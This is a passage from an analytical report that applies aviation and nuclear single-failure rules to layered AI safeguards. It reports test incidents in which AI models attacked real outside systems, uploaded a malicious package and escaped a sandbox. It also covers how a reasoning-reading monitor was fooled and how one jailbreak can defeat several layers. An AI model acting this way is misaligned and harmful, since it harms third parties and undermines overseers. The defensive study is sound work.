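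| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all rely on feedback, and they share five of the seven failure modes that Dung and Mai examine. If each shared failure mode, when it occurred, always defeated all three techniques, a developer that used all three would have five single points of failure. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard way of training language models, which all three techniques build on.

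Debate and representation engineering have much less overlap in their failure modes. Debate is vulnerable to collusion, sudden capability gains, emergent misalignment and hard-to-check work. Representation engineering is vulnerable to none of these, but it is vulnerable to early deception, which debate is meant to expose. However, both are marked "Yes" for generalization, so on the strict reading the pair still has a cut-set order of one. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair with no failure mode in common even if every "Unclear" is counted as "Yes", but Scientist AI offers no protection if developers find it too costly to build.

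The strict reading is too pessimistic, because Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They also based the entries on their judgment and reading of the literature, not on measurements, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Some entries do not match their explanations. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. With those two entries changed, the technique would have four failure modes instead of two and would no longer be among the two safest in the table.

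The "No" under cost for feedback-based training is also doubtful. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic tried a few related exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. It made one version with these exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In its September 2026 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic says it is reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. A company may therefore reject even a cheap addition to ordinary training if it seems to make the product worse.

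Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm a badly aligned model can do. A developer whose training methods all failed for the same reason might still have these safeguards.

### A misconfigured cybersecurity test

A clear recent example of a shared setting comes from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described runs in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, built by the outside testing company Irregular, had an open connection.

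Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had attacked outsiders. It later found a seventh, from January. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each broke into outside systems after losing contact with their assigned targets.

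| Barrier | Its condition in these runs |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
| Limits in the prompt | The prompts did not say which systems were off limits |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Anthropic had turned them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Monitoring | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of runs afterwards |
| The model's safety training | In place, but did not prevent the attacks |
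| The outside organizations' security | Weak passwords and other basic flaws let the models in |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) admits that the company depended mostly on the environment being set up correctly, when it needed several layers. The setting that left the connection open was not sufficient by itself, because a model also had to attack a real system. The missing layers don't count as separate events because they were certain to fail. A weakness in the target doesn't count either, because a model that can scan thousands of systems will almost certainly find a weak one. The minimal cut set therefore has two events, the open connection and the model's attack.

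The second event may not have been much of a barrier for Mythos 5. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its assigned limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. Those figures probably overstate the danger, since the test software was designed to provoke bad behavior. Still, if an open connection and an unsolvable task lead to an attack four times out of five, safety training adds little protection in that situation.

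The misconfiguration also weakened the model's restraint by making its prompt false. A model told that it has no internet access has a reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In replays, an unmistakable notice that a server was live on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. Weaker signs that the target was real did not change its actions, even when they led it to write that the target might be real. Anthropic therefore revised its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Because the false prompt explains part of the behavior, an analyst should treat the misconfiguration and the failure of the model's restraint as dependent events in the cut set.

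A clear limit in the prompt would have helped, though less as a run went on. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder was three turns old. The runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too. Because the connection was certain to be open and the classifiers were off, the model's behavior was the only event left in the cut set, so the order was one unless some other barrier was in place.

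The same setting affected other companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were one issue. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. AI companies deliberately switch off safeguards for such security tests, according to *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026). If the top event is that models from all four companies attack outsiders, the cut set had order five, because it needed one configuration error by the shared supplier and an attack by each of the four models. With four separate suppliers, the order would have been eight, because each supplier would have had to make its own error.

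Turning the classifiers off also mattered. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each of the three incidents it studied closely, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But the classifiers would have stopped the exercise almost immediately, because its instructions openly described hacking. Testers can't measure a model's hacking ability with these classifiers on, so they need other barriers.

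Anthropic now says that, by default, outside testers should run cybersecurity tests in a sealed environment, check the configuration beforehand, state the limits in the prompt and monitor each run live. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. A working live monitor adds a third event, its own failure, to the cut set.

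A capable enough model could remove one of the three again, because isolation is no longer independent of the model's behavior when the model can open the connection itself. In a separate incident disclosed in July, OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A monitor that reads the model's reasoning

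Two layers can also fail together because they rely on the same text. Anthropic tested whether a monitor it uses to review internal activity would have caught the attacks. The monitor's first stage, Opus 4.8, reads a record of another model's actions and written reasoning. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the rate rose to about 50 percent.

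Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The same faulty conclusion therefore weakened both the model's restraint and the monitor meant to catch its failures. An analyst who counted these two failures as separate events would report a cut set of order three, but the attack needed only two events, an open connection and the faulty conclusion.

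Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged the attack because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions alone would probably not have triggered a flag. Running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, would have caught both incidents, but it would need more computing and probably raise more false alarms.

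The experiment does not show whether it mattered that both models were versions of Claude. To find out, Anthropic could give the same records to another company's model and compare the flags.

Training can create the same dependence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to accidentally reward or penalize the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Such an error would affect the model's behavior and make a monitor that reads its reasoning less useful.

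### Harms missing from the list

Most safeguards target particular dangers. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, cover only a few subjects, and outside testers mostly attack them on the same ones. If a developer uses one list to train refusals, build classifiers and instruct monitors, a harm missing from that list can get past every layer without anyone defeating any of them. The omission is then a single point of failure. If the model still refuses because it has a broader sense of what is harmful, its refusal is a separate barrier and the cut set has order two.

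Adding layers does not help with harms missing from a list that all the layers share. Suppose that 5 percent of seriously harmful requests concern something not on the list, and that three independent layers each miss 1 percent of the rest. Together they miss about one in a million listed requests, but their overall miss rate is still about 5 percent. The gap in the list sets a floor on that rate, as a shared cause does in the beta factor model. Tests based on the same list would not reveal the gap, because they would measure only the miss rate for listed requests.

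Using models from different companies would not help either if they all received the same list. Similarly, an error in the specification for Knight and Leveson's experiment could have affected every program.

The 2026 incidents give some indirect evidence that such gaps occur. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits, so they did not show how severe the models' behavior could be in one. Another safeguard, which checks each action an AI agent proposes in Anthropic's coding tool, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the safeguard was instructed not to block the normal activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, which the attack closely resembled.

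Searches for past failures depend on definitions too. Anthropic's July review missed the January attack because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. But the first stage selected records with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so the search was not designed to find harms that left no such signs.

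A developer could reduce its dependence on one list of subjects by having different people write the instructions for different layers. It could also give one monitor an open question instead of a list, such as whether an action would harm anyone outside the task. That monitor would probably raise more false alarms, so it would be better suited to flagging actions for people to review later than to blocking them automatically.

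## Single-failure rules in engineering and what they would require of AI developers

A shared list, a wrong setting or one good jailbreak can make several AI safeguards depend on the same thing. Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and both have rules that in effect require a cut-set order of at least two. These rules have exemptions, and one of the regulators is now moving away from its version.

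### The aviation rule

In the United States, the design of a large passenger airplane has to pass two tests for any failure that would be catastrophic, meaning that it would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. The catastrophe must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. The current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule of the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the probabilities:

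| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous, such as a few serious injuries | About 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | No |

Under the guidance, engineers are to assume that any one part fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", so a manufacturer cannot meet the ban on single failures by calculating that a part is very reliable. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example where a failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen.

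The ban is the strictest single-failure rule in engineering, but it also exempts a short list of known single points of failure, which are handled in other ways. A spinning engine part can burst through its casing, and no design can ensure that this takes two failures, so other rules cover it. Cabin evacuation equipment is exempt because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment.

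### Hidden failures

A system can be designed to meet the ban and still be one failure away from catastrophe. Suppose a reactor has two pumps on separate feeds, so that the water stops only if both sides fail. If the standby pump seized last month and nobody noticed, the cut set has dropped from order two to order one, and a breakdown of the working pump would stop the water.

The FAA calls these latent failures and acknowledged in 2024 that its earlier rules had allowed them to leave an airplane one failure from catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, or else keep the time they stay hidden to a minimum. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, FAA rules add three conditions:

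- Adding further protection is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

Multiplying the last two limits gives about 1 in 100 million, ten times the general limit for a catastrophe. The general limit still applies, so a manufacturer has to do better than at least one of those two limits.

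The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to hidden failures in cut sets of any order. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even when a catastrophe needed three, four or five failures. The agency agreed and kept the limit as a requirement only for cut sets of two failures. A manufacturer can also avoid the general duty to remove a hidden failure by showing that the airplane meets its safety limits with that failure already present. The failure then has a probability of one in the calculation, as retraining did in the analysis of stolen weights.

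AI safeguards can fail silently too. A classifier might crash while the surrounding software lets requests through, or an update might send a monitor's alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads. Users making ordinary requests wouldn't notice. In a real case at Anthropic, some contractor traffic bypassed the biology classifiers while they still worked for other requests.

The added risk from leaving a layer untested is easy to estimate. In the earlier example, jailbreak J has a probability of 0.01, and an attacker who has it must still get past monitoring, which fails 20 percent of the time when it is running. Suppose monitoring also silently stops working at a random time about once a year, and each test finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair.

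| Time between tests | Share of time monitoring is down | Probability of J and a monitoring failure together |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Approaches 100 percent | Approaches 0.01 |
| A year | 37 percent | 0.0049 |
| A month | 4.1 percent | 0.0023 |
| A week | 1.0 percent | 0.0021 |
| A day | 0.1 percent | 0.0020 |

When a layer is tested often, the share of time it is down is about half its failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. To keep the chance of a hidden fault below the FAA's 1 in 1,000 right up to the next test, this developer would have to test monitoring about every nine hours. An airline could not test a part buried in a wing that often, but a developer can automate the tests by sending each layer a harmless marked request that it should always flag.

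Developers have to test each layer separately. If a developer sends a forbidden request to the whole stack and the stack refuses it, at least one layer works, but the other three could have failed. The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* similarly require that operators be able to test each channel of a reactor's shutdown systems independently, while the reactor is running, to find "losses of redundancy that may have occurred".

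The same criteria require shutdown systems to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if they lose power or connection. For a classifier, this would mean that the software blocks requests whenever the classifier does not respond. Customers would complain within minutes, which would expose a failure that might otherwise stay hidden. However, every classifier outage would also be an outage of the product.

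A marked request only shows that a layer is switched on. The developer also needs a fuller accuracy test after each change to the model or its safeguards. Neither test would reveal a new jailbreak.

### The nuclear single-failure criterion

The NRC requires a reactor's important safety systems to work despite any single failure. Its definition of a single failure covers common causes, because several failures that result from one occurrence count as one.

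The criterion has gaps, however. The text in force in August 2026 still describes the rules for passive parts of fluid systems, such as pipes, as "under development". It also lists simultaneous, nonrandom failures of redundant equipment among the matters that applicants must consider although the NRC has not fully specified the requirements. A plant needs two independent circuits from the outside grid, but they may share a switchyard, which resembles the two pumps on one feed. (The plant must have its own emergency power as well.)

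NRC staff also exempt some parts that they judge to have no credible chance of failing. The NRC's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion* (2019) traces this practice to a 1977 staff paper, which gave the example of a simple check valve, a valve that lets fluid flow in only one direction. Later experience suggested that check valves were less reliable than engineers had expected. In 1994 the agency narrowed the exemption for new designs that relied heavily on these valves, unless the applicant could show with test or operating data that they were reliable enough.

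In 2018 the reactor company NuScale asked for similar treatment for a new kind of valve in its emergency cooling system. NRC staff objected that the valve was more complex than a check valve, had never operated in a plant and had undergone only limited testing. The commissioners overruled them in 2019 and let the review proceed without assuming that the valve would fail to close. The staff's argument also applies to AI safeguards, most of which are new. A developer should have a long record for a layer before treating its failure as not credible, and a classifier deployed last month does not have that record.

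The NRC has considered alternatives to the criterion for more than 20 years. In a 2005 letter on the *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the search for the worst single failure had generally produced robust designs but had not always ensured enough reliability. Common causes, human errors and failures of supporting systems could defeat redundant equipment, and the NRC had added separate rules for several of these problems. The committee reported that the safety value of redundancy varied a hundredfold between systems, since removing a backup greatly increased the risk of core damage in some cases and barely changed it in others.

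NRC staff had drafted three alternatives:

| Alternative | What would change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plants would no longer have to plan for sufficiently unlikely sequences of failures, and might have to plan for some new ones |
| 2 | Systems that matter less to safety would need less redundancy |
| 3 | Each safety function would have a reliability target, with more redundancy and diversity against frequent events |

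The commissioners put off new rules in 2007. A new licensing route, described in the NRC's *Part 53* (2026), now goes further than any of these drafts by dropping the criterion altogether, because the criterion covers whether a part can fail but not how much that part matters to overall risk. Applicants instead evaluate the risk of the whole plant, along with defense in depth and performance monitoring. The route is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July the agency also proposed letting applicants on the older routes justify departures from the design criteria within their applications.

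This gives AI developers less reason than nuclear engineers to skip a minimum cut-set order and estimate only overall risk. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers have a few years of records on safeguards that change every few months. The failures AI developers most need to predict are also ones that attackers are trying to cause.

### Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

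The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had many backup power sources when an earthquake cut it off from the grid on March 11, 2011. Its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the site. The operator had planned for one of about 6 meters. Only one of the site's diesel generators kept working, and three reactors melted down.

Some of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater and stayed dry in a separate building, but they were useless because the water had reached the switchgear that connected them to the plant. An analyst who compared only the generators would have found different designs in different places and missed the switchgear that made them fail together.

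Under the NRC's definition, losing all that equipment to one wave would count as a single failure. The definition helps only if the analyst includes a wave of that height. Leaving the flood out of the fault tree makes the reported order too high, just as leaving out J did for the AI safeguards.

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, engineers knew about the single failure. The airplane's MCAS system could push its nose down automatically, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

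The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had put unwanted activation of MCAS in a less severe class. It assumed pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. In cut-set terms, Boeing treated a crash as requiring both a sensor failure and a failure by the crew. With several alarms sounding and the nose repeatedly dropping, the crew was far more likely to fail than Boeing had assumed.

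The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree, so one sensor alone can no longer trigger it. A law Congress passed in 2020 led the FAA to stress in its 2024 guidance that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots need to respond to them. An AI developer that counts human reviewers as a layer should likewise measure how long they take to respond to a real alert.

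### A single-failure rule for AI models

An AI version of the aviation rule could read: *No single failure or attacker success may cause a catastrophic harm, whatever its estimated probability.* The order of a set of safeguards depends on what the analyst counts, so the rule also needs counting instructions:

1. Define the catastrophic harm as a completed harm, unless one answer is enough to cause it.
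2. Assume that someone attempts it.
3. Count only the developer's own safeguards, and report outside defenses separately.
4. Count failures with a common cause, such as one jailbreak or one setting, as a single failure.
5. Leave out any failure that is more likely than not once the other events in the cut set have happened.
6. Treat a layer as failed if it has not passed its own test within a stated period.
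7. List every exception, with the reason for it.

The cutoff in the fifth instruction is a choice, and a stricter regulator might leave out any failure with more than a 10 percent chance. Applied to the four-layer example, where the basic events are failures of refusal training (R), the input classifier (I), the output classifier (O) and monitoring (M), the rule gives these results:

| Case | Minimal cut sets | Order | Result |
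|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak defeats more than one layer | RIOM | 4 | Passes |
| J defeats refusal training and both classifiers | JM; RIOM | 2 | Passes |
| The same, but monitoring has not passed a recent test | J; RIO | 1 | Fails |
| J defeats monitoring too | J; RIOM | 1 | Fails |
| J defeats the first three layers, and theft of the weights (W) is included | W; JM; RIOM | 1 | Fails |

The last case fails because a thief can almost certainly train away the refusals. Replacing W with the earlier theft tree changes the result for some attackers. The system passes against the illustrative criminal group, which needed three successes to steal the weights, but fails against an insider with persistent access, who needed only one. A developer that cannot stop such insiders, or a determined state, would have to list them as exceptions, much as aviation regulators handle bursting engine parts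 separately.

The first row shows a problem with copying the aviation rule. Engineers can list an airplane's parts and assume that each one fails in turn, but nobody has a list of possible jailbreaks, so a developer could pass by not looking for them. The rule therefore needs a default assumption. An analyst should assume that one jailbreak defeats every layer that judges the text of the conversation, unless extended attacks on the complete system give good reason to think otherwise. Test results support this fairly strong assumption, since single methods have repeatedly defeated refusal training and classifiers together.

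On that assumption, refusal training, both classifiers and any monitor that only reads conversations count as one layer. The four-layer example would pass only if monitoring also used information that a jailbreak does not alter, such as payment records or links between accounts, and adding a fifth AI model to read the same text would not help.

Developers also switch layers off for repairs and updates. The NRC's criteria generally require a shutdown system to keep its minimum redundancy while any one component is out of service. A developer needs order three in normal operation to keep order two with any one layer switched off. The alternative is to take the model offline or restrict it while the layer is off.

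### What current frameworks require

The largest developers publish frameworks describing the safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, came closest to a rule about order. Its standard for deploying more dangerous models called for a series of defensive layers, each designed to catch misuse that might pass through the earlier ones. A second classifier that misses the same requests as the first would not meet this standard, so the standard concerns how the layers fail together. But the policy did not specify a number of layers or address whether one method could defeat them all. In 2026 Anthropic began making much of its case in periodic reports that assess overall risk.

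Anthropic's strategy for Claude Fable 5 relied on monitoring to catch any jailbreak that worked, which implied a target cut-set order of two for broad attacks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, gives examples of claims a developer might make about its safeguards. One is that the model resists attempts to misuse it. Another is that if the model does help with a harmful task, monitoring will stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The second claim assumes that the first layer has failed, as an engineer would when testing a design against single failures. However, the framework does not require both claims to hold. The company judges whether the safeguards as a whole reduce the risk enough. The framework recommends defense in depth by name for the security of the model's weights.

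The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists possible safeguards such as safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Before the general release of a model that reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal body reviews it. The framework does not specify how many of these safeguards must be in place or require them to be independent.

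The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use safeguards that hold up under attack, including jailbreaks and retraining, and to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but a developer could meet both conditions with one excellent classifier.

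Published safety cases for misuse have the same gap. A single layer could pass the total-risk test in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* if it were hard enough for attackers to beat.

None of these documents sets a minimum order. Developers could adopt one in stages, starting with a list, for each catastrophic harm, of every event they believe would cause it alone. A public version could leave out details that would help attackers. Regulators and outside testers would need the full version, because an empty list might mean either that the developer had no single points of failure or that it had not looked for them.

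### Ways to raise the order

The FAA's guidance describes 11 techniques for designing airplanes that survive failures, including backup systems, separation, warnings and limits on a failure's effects. It says one technique is seldom enough. For AI models, four kinds of change can turn a single point of failure into a cut set of two or more events, but each leaves some single points of failure.

The first is to add layers that work by different mechanisms. The NRC's criteria require every water-cooled reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, and one of them must use control rods. An equivalent rule for AI would require at least one layer that is not a language model. In the tests described earlier, when an AI judge missed dangerous actions, fixed rules missed far fewer of them than other AI judges did. With such a layer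 in place, a jailbreak that misleads language models is no longer enough to get past every layer. But a rule layer built from the same list of dangers as the others will still miss whatever the list omits.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, and that they cannot get it for AI. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. For an AI agent, a guard that uses no AI might be a fixed cap on payments or a list of the only network addresses the agent may contact, and it would apply the same limit however a request was worded.

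These guards work better for checking actions than for checking answers. A program can easily check that a payment is under $500, but no short program can recognize every dangerous explanation of chemistry. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need AI to perceive their surroundings, which brings back some of the original problem. The guard must also be outside the agent's control, since an agent that can edit the list of addresses could defeat it.

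Separate teams and suppliers mainly protect against human mistakes. If one group configures the classifiers and another configures monitoring, a single wrong setting is less likely to disable both. The nuclear criteria similarly separate the system that shuts a reactor down from the systems that run it. The developer can also require two people to approve any change that switches off a layer, so that one person's bad decision isn't enough to disable it. Separate teams do less against jailbreaks, because layers built by different people can still fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

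Finally, limits outside the model can stop a harm after every AI safeguard has failed. A DNA synthesis company can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a bank can delay a large transfer. These limits matter most after a leak, because they do not depend on how the attacker got the model's help. If D is the failure of such a limit, the theft cut set W becomes WD. The rule above counts these limits separately because the developer rarely controls them.

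| Change | A jailbreak that defeats all text-reading layers | A wrong setting that disables several layers | A danger missing from a shared list | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer with a different mechanism | Removed, if the layer does not rely on the text | Remains if the layer shares the setting | Remains if the layer uses the list | Remains |
| A simple guard without AI | Removed for actions, remains for answers | Remains if the setting also disables the guard | Removed if the guard limits actions whatever their subject | Remains |
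| Separate teams and suppliers | Usually remains | Removed, if no setting is shared | Removed if each team writes its own list | Remains |
| A limit outside the model | Removed for harms that must pass the limit | Removed for those harms | Removed if the outside party checks for the danger | Removed for those harms |

No single row removes all four for every harm. A developer that wanted order two throughout would need several of these changes, along with stronger security for the weights. Each extra layer that can block a harmful request can also block a harmless one, so developers have a reason to begin with the worst harms.

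### Order and probability

The main objection to a minimum order is that it ignores probability. If one design fails whenever a single one-in-a-billion event occurs, and another fails only when two independent events with a probability of 0.3 each occur together, the second design has a 0.09 probability of failing. It is 90 million times more likely to fail than the first, yet it passes a rule that requires order two, and the first does not.

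The arithmetic is right, so order should not be the only test. The aviation rule avoids the problem by also limiting the probability.

Regulators should ban a single failure that could cause a catastrophe even if its calculated chance is one in a billion, because engineers cannot observe that probability directly and the calculation may be wrong. Confirming it by testing would take billions of tests without a failure. The FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too variable and uncertain.

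Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the analyst has made a serious mistake, and that such a mistake would make the layer fail one time in ten. This possibility adds 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001, to the probability of failure. The true probability is therefore about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the calculated figure of one in a billion.

We can compare that layer with two ordinary ones, each with a calculated failure rate of one in 1,000 and the same chance of a serious mistake.

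| Design | Calculated probability of failure | Probability allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, with independent mistakes | 1 in a million | About 1 in 830,000 |
| Two layers, where one mistake weakens both | 1 in a million | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Two layers, where one mistake makes both fail on the same requests | 1 in a million | About 1 in 9,900 |
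| Two layers that each fail 30 percent of the time | 9 in 100 | About 9 in 100 |

On paper, the single layer is 1,000 times safer than the pair of ordinary layers. When we allow for mistakes, the pair is about 80 times safer than the single layer if the mistakes are independent, and nine times safer if one mistake weakens both layers. The pair loses this advantage if the mistake makes both layers fail on the same requests, because the mistake is then a common cause of failure and the true cut-set order is one.

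The case for a minimum order therefore depends on how well developers know their probabilities. Nuclear engineers know many of theirs well enough that a strict count sometimes adds cost but little safety, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found. For AI models, an unknown jailbreak can suddenly raise a layer's miss rate from near zero to near one, so an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious error is probably optimistic. A second barrier is most valuable then, provided the same jailbreak does not defeat it. Two layers that each fail 30 percent of the time would satisfy a two-layer minimum but still fail together too often, so developers should also have to meet a limit on probability.
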